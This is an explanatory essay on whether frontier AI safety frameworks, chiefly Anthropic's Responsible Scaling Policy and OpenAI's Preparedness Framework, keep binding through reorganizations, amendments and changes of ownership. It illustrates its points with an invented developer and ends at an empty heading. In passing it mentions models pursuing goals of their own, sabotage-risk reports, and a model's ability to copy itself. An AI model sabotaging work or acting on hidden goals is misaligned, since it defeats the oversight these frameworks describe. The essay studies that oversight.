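# Whether frontier AI safety frameworks bind through corporate reorganizations

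## Frontier safety frameworks and the kinds of corporate reorganization

A frontier safety framework is an AI developer's published policy for handling severe risks from its most capable models. It sets out which abilities would make a model too dangerous to train or release, and which safeguards must be in place first. For example, a developer might promise in its framework that one team will test every new model for such abilities, then split that team between a product group and a research group. If the framework's wording stays the same, it may be unclear who must test the next model.

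A company that splits the team that tests its models is still bound, in one sense, by its promise to test them, because the company that made the promise still exists. But testing happens only when particular people have the job, skill, computers and time to do it, and after the split it may be unclear who those people are. Each half of the team may assume that the other half kept the work. Companies reorganize constantly, mostly for reasons unrelated to safety, so testing can be missed without anyone intending to break the promise.

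### Who publishes frameworks, and what goes into them

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 1.0 took effect on September 19, 2023, as Anthropic (2026) records in its list of versions. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a 2026 analysis for the research organisation GovAI, count 11 other companies that have since adopted something similar. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) gives the same total and lists the others: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA, Cohere, Magic, Naver and G42. (METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, also claims to have introduced the idea.)

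Twenty companies have agreed to publish a frontier safety framework, but only twelve frameworks exist. Sixteen of the companies made the commitment at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more have joined since.

Most frameworks are based on capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the ability to significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use chemical or biological weapons. For models that reach it, Anthropic promises automated filters on dangerous requests, controls on which trusted users may bypass the filters, and a set of security measures. The current text is version 3.4, from July 2026, which METR's *Published company policies* still listed as the latest in mid-November.

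OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels. A model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. OpenAI first placed a model at Critical in September 2026, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

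The twelve documents differ considerably. In December 2025, METR found capability thresholds in nine of them, conditions for halting a release in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. That count predates Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite, in which, as Williams and Freund point out, the company dropped its general commitment to pause. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) also criticizes companies for setting their thresholds ad hoc and with limited justification. Loose thresholds make reorganizations more consequential because they leave more to the judgment of whoever reads the test results.

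### The chain of tasks

Applying a framework's thresholds to an actual model involves five tasks: testing the model, judging from the results whether it has crossed a threshold, recommending safeguards, deciding whether training or release goes ahead, and overseeing the process from outside the daily work. The duty-holder for a task is whoever is responsible for it under the framework, which may be a person, a committee, a team or just "the company".

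Testing a model is laborious. METR reports that to assess the biological risks of one earlier model, Anthropic ran trials of how much it helped novices, checked whether it could do parts of the work of acquiring a pathogen on its own, and measured its accuracy on a public set of biology questions. A careless test can make a dangerous model look harmless, so seven of the twelve developers also state that they will try to draw out a model's full abilities when they test it. Testing requires computing power and specialists, who need access to the model early enough for their findings to matter.

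Companies differ most in the next three tasks. At OpenAI, a Capabilities Report covers whether a model has crossed a threshold, and a Safeguards Report covers the protections. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal committee of safety leaders, reviews both and can recommend anything from approving the release to requiring more tests or stronger protections. OpenAI's leadership then makes the final decision, so it holds the decision right, which is the authority to approve, delay or stop the training or release of a model.

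At Anthropic, "internal subject matter experts" assess the risks and draft a report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who is responsible for carrying out the policy, then decide together whether the assessment is adequate and what follows for development and release. The RSO therefore shares the right to decide, whereas a seat on OpenAI's advisory committee does not by itself give anyone a share of that right.

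As the last step, Anthropic's chief executive and RSO send their decision, with the report and the internal feedback on it, to the company's board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body outside management that helps choose the board. They usually do this after deciding, so the board and the LTBT are told of the decision but do not make it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from November, is the company's most recent account of its own process. A model must pass one safety review to move from research to use by employees, and another to move from there to the public. The conclusions "may be reviewed" with the SAG, and the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them, which leaves open whether either body will be involved.

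Developers are often vague about who performs these tasks. Amazon's framework, in the passage METR reproduces, leaves it to "the development team" to apply safeguards once a model crosses a threshold. Google DeepMind refers to an "appropriate governance function" that must approve a safety case and to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" that review the framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades the documents, faulted Google DeepMind for disclosing no more than that. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a scorecard from a group that campaigns on AI risk, makes the broader complaint that even the fuller frameworks recently published by five leading companies sometimes lack clear decision authority.

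Vague wording survives any reorganization, because whichever body takes over the work counts as the appropriate one. But it also leaves outsiders, and perhaps most insiders, unable to tell when the work has stopped.

### Four kinds of reorganization

A reorganization is any change in who reports to whom or in who owns the company. A duty comes through one intact if it still has a holder, the same decision right, enough staff and computing power, and someone who would notice its neglect. Different changes put different tasks at risk, and an invented developer, Larkfield, makes this easier to follow. Larkfield's framework is clearer than most real ones:

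| Task | Duty-holder at Larkfield |
|---|---|
| Test each model | The Evaluations team (nine people) |
| Judge whether it has crossed a threshold | The head of safety |
| Recommend safeguards | A committee of the heads of safety, security and product |
| Decide on training and release | The chief executive |
| Oversee | Three independent directors on the board |

**A leader leaves.** Larkfield's head of safety resigns. The Evaluations team keeps testing, but no one is in her post to receive the results. The task most at risk is the judgement about thresholds. She also sat on the committee, so its recommendations now come from security and product alone. Larkfield will probably name an acting head, and little may change if it picks her deputy. But if it picks the head of product, who has a launch date to meet, the person judging whether the model is dangerous will be the one who most wants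 it released.

Attaching a duty to a post rather than an individual helps because colleagues and directors can see when the post is empty. Anthropic also promises to maintain the position of Responsible Scaling Officer, so abolishing the post without changing the policy would itself breach the policy. But a new holder does not automatically know what the last one knew. If the outgoing head of safety had let two borderline models through on the understanding that a third would be treated more harshly, her successor may not know about that understanding.

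**The company splits or dissolves a team.** This mainly threatens testing. Suppose Larkfield sends five evaluators to the security department, where they keep testing whether models can hack, and four to research, where a new manager gives them other work. The biological tests then stop, although nobody decided to stop them. The promise to run them is still in the published text, but nobody carries it out, so it has become a lapsed duty.

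The head of safety receives a thorough report on hacking and nothing on biology. A busy person can easily take the missing report as good news, and she judges that the model has crossed no threshold. The committee then recommends no extra safeguards, and the chief executive approves the release. All of them have done their jobs on the information they had. Larkfield might have been safer if it had dissolved the team, since a total absence of test results is hard to overlook. To split the team without harm, a page of notes on which half inherits which test would have been enough, provided that the new managers agreed to it and gave people time for the work.

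**The company merges a team into another division.** Larkfield moves all nine evaluators into the product division. They run the same tests, and anyone comparing the framework with the staff list will find nothing missing. But the head of product now sets their pay, priorities and share of the computers. Testing may shrink from six weeks to two. The head of safety still judges the results, but she no longer directs the evaluators and sees only what the product division sends her.

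There is a case for such mergers because evaluators who work beside the engineers get models earlier, and the engineers can fix problems the week they appear instead of arguing about them later. Whether Larkfield's move strengthens or weakens the chain depends mostly on whether the head of safety can still order more tests and delay the release until they are done. An organization chart doesn't show this, so the company and its critics can sincerely describe the same merger in opposite terms.

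**The company changes its legal form or its owner.** This puts the top of the chain at risk, the decision and the oversight, and sometimes the promise itself. Three versions are worth separating:

- Larkfield converts from a company under a charity's control into an ordinary corporation. The staff and the tests stay the same, but the directors now answer to different people, and the new board may have no seats for the three who oversaw safety.
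- A larger firm buys all of Larkfield's shares. Larkfield survives as a company and so does its framework, in which the chief executive still makes the final decision. In practice the chief executive now has a boss, who has signed nothing.
- A larger firm buys the models and the computers and hires the staff, leaving the old company behind. Larkfield still has a framework and no longer has any models. The buyer has the models and perhaps no framework. The nine evaluators might go on testing for months simply because nobody told them to stop.

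Reorganizations often combine several of these changes. For example, a buyer might take over a developer and move its evaluators into the buyer's own product division, and the head of safety might leave. If the biological tests have stopped a year later, it may be impossible to tell which change ended them.

### Policy, contract and statute

How much Larkfield's buyer must honour depends on what sort of promise Larkfield made.

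A voluntary policy is a company's statement about its own conduct, which the company can amend under its own rules. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy a "voluntary framework", and the *International AI Safety Report*'s November 2025 update notes that many of the measures in such frameworks are voluntary. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) also cites a study that found companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments inconsistently and had done worst on protecting model weights, the files that make up a trained model. An outsider cannot normally sue a company for departing from its own policy, but Anthropic has argued that the law should explicitly prohibit developers from lying about their compliance with their frameworks.

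A contract is a promise to a particular party in exchange for something. If Larkfield sells its model to a chain of hospitals and agrees to run the biological tests before each update, the hospitals can sue if it does not, and Larkfield cannot change the clause alone. Other people harmed by a dangerous model generally cannot enforce the contract. Contracts also tend to survive a change of owner better than policies do. The company remains bound when a buyer takes its shares, but when a buyer takes only the models and staff, the contract usually does not transfer unless the buyer accepts it.

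A statute binds everyone it covers, whether or not they agreed to it, and a public authority can enforce it. California's SB 53 obliges large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, and in Europe a Code of Practice sets out comparable duties under the EU's AI Act. These laws took much of their content from the companies. Williams and Freund describe the voluntary frameworks as a foundation for the laws, and the think tank CSIS found in *Toward a Federal Framework* that the American state bills that became law were the modest ones that mirrored industry practice.

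The same promise can therefore be a policy in one document and a legal duty in another. Anthropic has a separate compliance framework for its statutory obligations, so a promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy does not become a legal duty just because California requires a framework. If Larkfield did the same, its evaluators would have to find out which document contained the promise to run the biological tests before they could say whether the split had broken the law or only company policy.

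## What it means for a framework to bind, and how it can be amended

Companies, critics and regulators mean different things when they call a framework binding. They may mean that the company has made a definite written promise, such as "we will run these tests", that its staff do what the text describes, or that a court or regulator can make the company comply. A framework can bind in one of these senses without binding in the others.

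### Text, practice and enforcement

Anthropic's staff did not fully follow its policy in the first year, although the text was clear and an officer was in charge of it. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its compliance and listed several lapses. It had promised to test its models every three months, but it finished the latest round three days late. Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step before it answers. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, which is easy to believe of the three-day delay.

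A company can also do safety work that its framework does not bind it to continue. Since February 2026 Anthropic has published a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals that it describes as "not hard commitments". One goal was to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) that did at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that Anthropic finished this in October, almost three months early. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes other voluntary steps that the company hopes "to formalize over time". Staff are already doing this work, but the policy would not stop Anthropic from dropping it.

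The rules a regulator can enforce can differ from both a company's written policy and its practice. Anthropic has a separate compliance framework for its legal duties, which may be less thorough than its voluntary policy in places. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi relays a complaint from the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin that this framework has no binding provisions on internal deployment, meaning the company's own use of its models. If Calvin is right, the framework gives a regulator nothing to enforce on internal use.

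An enforceable framework also does not guarantee that anyone does the work it describes. If Larkfield, the invented developer, wrote its biological tests into the framework it publishes under California law and its evaluators then stopped running them, the state could seek a penalty, but the tests would remain undone until it found out.

### Four tests for a duty after a reorganization

A reorganization normally leaves a framework's text and the law unchanged, so any damage is to how people carry out the framework. Four tests help find that damage: whether each duty still has a named holder, whether that person can still make the same decisions, whether they still have enough staff and computing power, and whether someone else would still notice if the duty were neglected.

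Suppose Larkfield has promised to control who can copy the weights of its strongest model. Each month the head of security checks the list of people with access, and she has the authority to remove anyone who should not be on it. Larkfield then abolishes her post and moves her group into the infrastructure department, under a vice-president.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Named holder | The head of security | The framework still names her post, which no longer exists |
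| Same decision right | She cuts off access on her own authority | The vice-president asks the research director first |
| Staff and compute | Two engineers, three days a month | One engineer, who also handles outages |
| Someone who would notice | An independent director reads her monthly report | The director gets one line in a general infrastructure summary |

The missing name probably matters least, although it looks worst on paper. The vice-president knows that he has inherited the checks, and Larkfield could fix the problem by changing a few words. Losing the decision right is more serious, and nobody outside the company would see it. If the person who should lose access were the research director's best engineer, halfway through a late project, the old head of security would have cut him off and argued about it afterwards. The vice-president would ask the research director, who might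 tell him to wait until next month.

Next month there is an outage, and the one remaining engineer skips the check. The director cannot tell from a single line whether the check found no problems or never happened. None of the failures in the table would have ended the duty alone, but together they nearly have. An outsider who compared the framework with the organization chart would have spotted only the failure involving the job title.

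Real frameworks do better on some of these tests than on others. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) assigns many duties to a named officer, the RSO. These include overseeing that the work gets sufficient resources, but the policy sets no amount. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have promised minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals, which would have been cheap and given outsiders something to check.

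Anthropic has put more effort into making sure that breaches are noticed. Staff can report suspected breaches anonymously, and at least one recipient of the reports must be an executive who does not answer to the RSO. The board gets a quarterly update on the reports. About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside review of whether it followed its main procedures, though the reviewers do not judge "substantive outcomes". At Larkfield, such a reviewer could establish that the access checks had taken place, but would not assess whether they were any good.

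An outside reviewer with a wider brief can question the judgement itself. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, assessing how dangerous its models are and whether their benefits justify the danger. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

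Five days later Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. In its amended prospectus for potential shareholders, the company attributed this to "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). METR's review may not have prompted the announcement, since the company had already warned in an earlier amendment that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

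METR could do this only because Anthropic let it see private data, and Anthropic kept the right to redact what METR published. thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions covered some of the findings that had most shaped METR's conclusions. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat reprinted in *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that full details would help other companies go faster. That worry is reasonable, but the arrangement means that the outsider best placed to notice a problem depends on the company for access and for permission to explain what it found.

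### Does a promise outlive the people who carried it out?

Some people would say that none of this affects whether a framework binds. Their argument runs:

1. The company made the promise.
2. The company outlives its teams.
3. A promise lasts until whoever made it withdraws it.
4. So the promise survives any change to the teams.

The opening premise is mostly right. Frameworks are written in the name of "we", and Anthropic's board approves the text of its policy. Nobody would accept that a promise had lapsed because its drafter had resigned. But the premise covers only promises, and frameworks also contain many statements that aren't promises. Anthropic says it "will strive" to advance its recommendations for the industry and "would strongly consider" pausing in some situations. Future management could disregard these statements without breaking a promise.

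A company outlives its teams, so its promise to follow a safety framework still applies when a leader leaves or a team splits or merges. If a buyer takes only the models and staff, the promise stays with the original company, where it is useless because there is nothing left to test.

The most problematic premise is that a promise lasts until its maker withdraws it. Companies can easily withdraw promises because they write the rules for amending their own frameworks. Some promises can also lapse without being withdrawn, because they apply only under certain conditions. For instance, one of Anthropic's promises to delay development holds only while the company believes it has a significant lead over its competitors. A promise's meaning can also change while its wording stays the same. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer decides how to interpret its policy, so a new officer could change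 what the policy requires by reading a sentence more narrowly than the last one did, and no changelog would record the difference.

The argument does establish that Larkfield is to blame if its tests stop after a split. Larkfield would have broken its word, and it could not excuse itself by saying that the responsible team no longer exists. Employees could report the breach and critics could cite the text, but none of that would get the next model tested.

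The opposing argument is that a promise is not kept unless someone is responsible for it, because keeping it takes work and people do not do work that is nobody's job. This is closer to how companies behave, though there are exceptions.

A company can usually keep a promise not to do something without anyone having to act. Anthropic, for example, has promised not to impose contracts that would discourage staff from raising safety concerns in public, though a new head of legal could accidentally break that promise by using an old template. Automated work can also continue for a while after the person responsible for it moves on. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), every covered model goes through automated tests before release, and the scripts for such tests would probably keep running after the people who wrote them moved to another department. Someone would have to decide what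 to do once a new model broke the scripts or became so capable that the scores meant little.

Assigning a commitment to an owner does not guarantee that it is kept either, as Anthropic's late tests in 2024 showed. Timing also matters, because Larkfield breaks its promise to test each new model when it ships the next model untested, not when it dissolves the team. Until the next model ships, it can give the job to someone else. A month without an owner may do no harm at a developer that releases two models a year, but it could include several breaches at one that updates its models every week.

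The opposing argument is more useful for judging whether a dangerous model will get past the safeguards, and the argument from the company's survival for deciding who should be held responsible if one does.

### How a duty ends without a breach

A company can also end a duty by amending its framework, after which there is no promise left to break.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which cannot veto a change under this rule. Read literally, the rule requires both officers to propose a change, so an RSO who refused could delay one, at least until the company appointed someone else. The company must publish the new version no later than the day it takes effect, so the public may not learn of an amendment until that day. It must also record the differences in a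 changelog and keep the current text on its website.

Anthropic has used the procedure often:

| Version | Effective date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 19, 2023 | Original policy |
| 2.0 | October 15, 2024 | Up to six months between full rounds of tests instead of three; more flexible testing methods |
| 2.1 | March 31, 2025 | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes; threshold for AI research split into two |
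| 2.2 | May 14, 2025 | Protection against sophisticated insiders dropped from a security standard |
| 3.0 | February 24, 2026 | Complete rewrite |
| 3.1 | April 2, 2026 | Clearer threshold for AI research; statement that Anthropic remains free to pause |
| 3.2 | April 29, 2026 | The Trust may request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | May 26, 2026 | Revised threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
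| 3.4 | July 8, 2026 | AI research threshold revised again; fewer staff guaranteed the unredacted Risk Reports |

Some of these changes strengthened oversight and others loosened it, and some bear directly on the four tests. Version 3.2 gave the Trust more power to bring in outsiders who might notice a problem. Version 3.4 reduced the number of employees who could notice one, because Anthropic now promises to share its unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees instead of all staff who have regular clearance. Anthropic said it made this change because the company was growing and some of the information was very sensitive.

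Anthropic missed its three-month testing deadline and then, in version 2.0 of its framework, extended the deadline to six months, arguing that frequent rounds had produced rushed work. Version 2.2 narrowed a security standard in the same month that Anthropic first applied the standard to its models. The company said the relevant danger came from large numbers of users getting around a model's safeguards, and that theft by an employee would add little to that danger.

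The clearest case is from February 2026. Under version 2.2, a model that could do the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic would cross a threshold called AI R&D-4. The company would then have to produce an "affirmative case", a document that identifies the main risks of a model pursuing goals of its own and explains how Anthropic had reduced them. On February 10, Anthropic announced that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed this threshold, but that ruling it out with confidence was becoming harder. Two weeks later, version 3.0 took effect without the threshold or the requirement to produce an affirmative case.

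Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 although it had concluded that the threshold did not require one, and Williams and Freund expect the new Risk Reports to contain some of the same analysis. But Anthropic could soon have been required to publish a particular document, and that requirement no longer applied.

When a company reorganizes, whether it breaches its framework depends on the order of events. Suppose Larkfield dissolves its Evaluations team in March and removes the biological tests from its framework in June. It breaks its promise if it ships an untested model in April, but not if it ships the same model in July. If Larkfield had amended the framework before dissolving the team, it would have broken no promise, though outsiders could have disputed the changelog entry. If it never amends the framework, no one carries out the duty and the text misleads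 everyone who relies on it.

Published changes are much better than silent ones. California now requires large developers to publish and justify material changes to the frameworks they maintain under state law. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also has a section on how the company's policy had changed since the previous report. These measures don't prevent a company from weakening its promises, but they make it harder to do so unnoticed.

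### Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy is the largest amendment so far to any of the company's promises. Anthropic had previously described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Readers took this as a promise to pause if the safeguards were not ready. Version 3.0 dropped that language.

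In its place, Anthropic divided its policy into commitments it will keep regardless of what other companies do and recommendations for the whole industry. It commits to keep at least its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, to publish the Roadmap and the Risk Reports, and to have the board and the Trust approve a Risk Report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other developers already pose. More demanding measures, such as security strong enough to stop a state from stealing model weights, are now industry recommendations.

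A duty to delay survives in two situations. Both concern a "highly capable" model, which for now means one that crosses the AI research threshold:

- **Anthropic is ahead.** It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
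- **Competitors are careful.** Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

There is no such duty if several companies are close together and at least one of them is careless. Yet Anthropic gives this situation as its main reason for the rewrite. The company argues that if it paused while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. It also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

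Anthropic gave other reasons too. Thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial had not settled the matter, partly because stronger models were available by the time it ended. Governments had done less than Anthropic had hoped. One company might also be unable to meet the policy's higher levels alone. The research organisation RAND, for example, had judged the strongest of its own security standards "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels so loosely that it would always meet them, but thought this would defeat the point of the policy.

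Williams and Freund were rather negative about the rewrite at first but became more positive as they studied it. They still think that dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks without adding anything in return. They also object that the new system relies heavily on self-reporting, since Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress. But they prefer an honest account of a company's limits to a promise it would not keep.

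They also point out that the original policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened this exception to cover any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. On this view, the company always had a way out, and version 3.0 merely made it easier to see. However, Anthropic used to start with strict requirements that it could relax if others were lax, whereas it now starts with looser ones that it tightens if others are strict or far behind.

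Calvin is more critical, and cites the rewrite as part of the evidence that Anthropic has abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. According to thezvi, Amodei replied with a list of decisions in which the company had put safety first, including a delay to its Mythos model. thezvi accepts that these decisions required sacrifices, but thinks that in several cases other considerations had forced Anthropic to make them.

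The disagreement depends on what Anthropic would have done if the old promise had required it to pause. Williams and Freund already thought a pause was unlikely. If they are right, the promise bound the company only on paper, and little was lost except a reason to embarrass it. If a pause was a real possibility, the rewrite removed the strongest constraint in the policy. Nobody can settle this from the record, because Anthropic deliberately made the change before its models reached the levels at which the promise would have been hardest to keep.

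The November 2026 announcement gives some idea of what remains. Anthropic's threshold for AI research requires, roughly, that the company observes or expects two years' worth of progress in one year, and that AI's own contribution plausibly explains much of the speed-up. Because the company has determined that it has met this threshold, it must, among other things, do ambitious security research, keep complete logs of its critical AI development work and get outside review of its Risk Reports, whatever its rivals are doing. Whether it must also delay anything depends on its view of its competitors, and on whether it has a highly capable model or will have one imminently. According to Zinner, the day before the announcement Anthropic had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

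Version 3.1 added a statement that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, and Amodei has written that the company would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Both statements may be sincere, but the RSO cannot enforce a freedom to pause.

None of this required a reorganization. The policy kept its RSO, and the board and the Trust kept their roles in the process, so comparing the organization charts from before and after February 2026 would have revealed no problem. The four tests are useful only for duties that are still in the text.

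### OpenAI's changes of April 2025

An amendment can change which risks a framework covers. In April 2025, version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework removed persuasion from the categories that OpenAI tracks. OpenAI explained that the framework deals with severe harm, which it defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, and that persuasion does not fit that definition. It said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behavior, limits on the use of its products for political campaigning, and investigations of misuse.

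OpenAI's decision to stop tracking persuasion under its framework is defensible. A slow change in public opinion is hard to measure in deaths or dollars, and OpenAI argues that many of the remedies lie with society as a whole. But the framework requires testing, review by the Safety Advisory Group and safeguards before release only for the categories that OpenAI tracks, so it no longer requires any of these steps for persuasion. OpenAI staff may be studying persuasion as hard as before, but if a reorganization moved them to other work, stopping that research would not breach the framework.

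OpenAI also moved nuclear and radiological risks, and a model's ability to survive and copy itself, into a new group of "research categories". It promises to develop its understanding and tests for these but sets no thresholds. But it made AI self-improvement a separate tracked category.

The other change lets OpenAI adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The framework says OpenAI "may adjust" them, but it must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also publicly acknowledge the adjustment and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

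These conditions are stricter than the exception in Anthropic's old policy because OpenAI must always be more protective than the company it is responding to. But they are weaker than they look, because they are easiest to meet when the world is already in the most danger. Once a rival has released a dangerous model with hardly any safeguards, one more such model may add little to the overall risk, and OpenAI can be more protective than that rival with little effort.

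The clause lets OpenAI lower a requirement without amending the framework, so an outsider who followed only the changelog could miss the change. The public acknowledgement would reveal it, but OpenAI does not name in the clause who must make that acknowledgement. In the same document, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any model reached the Critical level. It announced a rewrite of the framework in August 2026, a few weeks before it placed Astra at that level.

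## Duties given to a single officer, as at Anthropic

Many of the duties in Anthropic's policy belong to one person, the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), and the company promises to maintain that position. Williams and Freund list the appointment of an RSO among the procedural promises in the policy's first version, and Anthropic has kept the post since.

### Six duties

Anthropic gives the RSO six duties and notes that there may be others. Some of them also involve other people:

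| The RSO's duty | Who else the policy involves |
|---|---|
| Propose updates to the policy | The chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) |
| Approve decisions to develop or release models, based on the risk assessments | The chief executive, and sometimes the board and the LTBT |
| Check that major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, fit the policy | Nobody named |
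| Oversee how staff carry out the policy, including whether the work gets enough resources | Nobody named |
| Receive and deal with reports of possible breaches | At least one executive who does not report to the RSO |
| Make judgement calls about what the policy means | Nobody named |

The duties the RSO holds alone would be the easiest to neglect. If the post were empty during a launch, the chief executive would notice that a signature was missing. But if nobody checked a contract with a large customer, Anthropic might not find out until the customer demanded something the policy forbids. The contract would still bind the company after a new RSO arrived.

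Anthropic has no published rule for what happens if the RSO and the chief executive disagree about a Risk Report. On the most natural reading, both must approve, so the RSO can block a release. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, counts these approvals among the few parts of the policy that matter and calls them "veto points". He also thinks the policy as a whole depends on trust, since Anthropic can change it at any time. It may be simpler for the chief executive to replace an RSO who refuses to sign, which nothing in the policy prevents.

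The board and the LTBT must also approve any Risk Report that relies heavily on the dangers of other companies' models, but Anthropic does not specify who decides whether a report meets that description. The decision presumably falls to the RSO, since it is a judgement about how to apply the policy. The RSO would then be deciding whether to involve two bodies that could overrule the RSO and the chief executive.

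Anthropic handles a similar question better elsewhere in the policy. A public Risk Report counts as "significantly redacted" if any one of the RSO, the chief executive, the board or the LTBT believes that it omits too much for outsiders to assess the report. The same rule would work for reports that rely on the dangers of other companies' models.

### Why a post outlasts a team

The Responsible Scaling Officer judges risk assessments written by "subject matter experts" whom the policy doesn't name, so Anthropic can rearrange its safety staff without amending the policy.

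According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Anthropic moved dozens of technical employees, mostly from groups that train and run its models, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards in late 2026. At the end of November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that more than 100 others would follow, including some senior technical leaders. He also postponed the first stage of training for the next frontier model from November to January, and said that no incident had prompted the delay.

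This reorganization probably strengthened Anthropic's safety work, and it required no change to the policy's wording. But Anthropic could also reverse it without changing the policy. If it moved all these people back in the spring, the term "subject matter experts" would still apply to those who remained, even if there were only three.

A single post survives a reorganization better than a team does. Anthropic can refill the post of Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) with one appointment, whereas a new team takes months to hire and has to learn its predecessors' tools. Abolishing the post also requires the board's approval, while a manager can usually dissolve a team alone. And because some steps require the RSO's signature, an empty post causes problems that a missing team might not.

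However, an RSO can do little without a team. If the biology experts have left, the officer can refuse to approve a model but cannot find out whether it is dangerous. The RSO's duty to oversee resources is supposed to prevent this, but it does not include a budget or the power to reassign staff. An RSO probably could not have moved 100 engineers without Amodei's agreement.

### What the policy leaves open

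Anthropic sets no term for the Responsible Scaling Officer and does not specify who can appoint or remove them. The policy calls the officer "a designated member of staff", and the chief executive probably makes the choice. Neither the board nor the Long-Term Benefit Trust has to approve it, and Anthropic does not promise to announce it.

The LTBT could intervene only indirectly. It will be able to elect and remove the directors who make up a majority of the board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before the company sold shares to the public. But it cannot directly dismiss even the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. To protect an RSO whom Amodei wanted to remove, the trustees would have to persuade the directors or start replacing them, and the RSO would probably be gone before they finished.

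There is also no deputy, no deadline for filling a vacancy, and no rule on whether approvals stop in the meantime. A promise to maintain a position could mean that someone will always hold it, or only that Anthropic will not abolish it. The RSO would normally decide which reading is right, but during a vacancy there would be no RSO to do so.

Anthropic also does not prevent the RSO from holding another executive job. Its standards for the outsiders who review its Risk Reports are much stricter. Neither reviewers nor anyone above them in their own organisation can have a financial interest in Anthropic, and reviewers cannot be related to, in a relationship with or living with anyone at the company. None of these rules apply to the RSO, and both people known to have held the post are co-founders, who presumably own a lot of Anthropic's stock.

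There is a reasonable case for appointing a co-founder or senior executive as RSO. An RSO has to be able to tell the chief executive that a launch must wait, and a co-founder with years of technical experience is more likely to be heard than a newly hired compliance specialist. A senior executive may also learn about problems earlier. But the officer's other job may depend on the model being released, and the RSO's work is easy to postpone when both jobs are busy. A full-time RSO who reported to the board would have fewer conflicts of interest but might be ignored. It is hard to say which arrangement would work better, though a full-time RSO would have more time to read the contracts.

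Read literally, the policy would even allow the chief executive to appoint himself Responsible Scaling Officer, and one person would then give both halves of the joint approval. Anthropic's directors would presumably object, but they could not base their objection on the policy's text.

### McCandlish, Kaplan and an uncertain present

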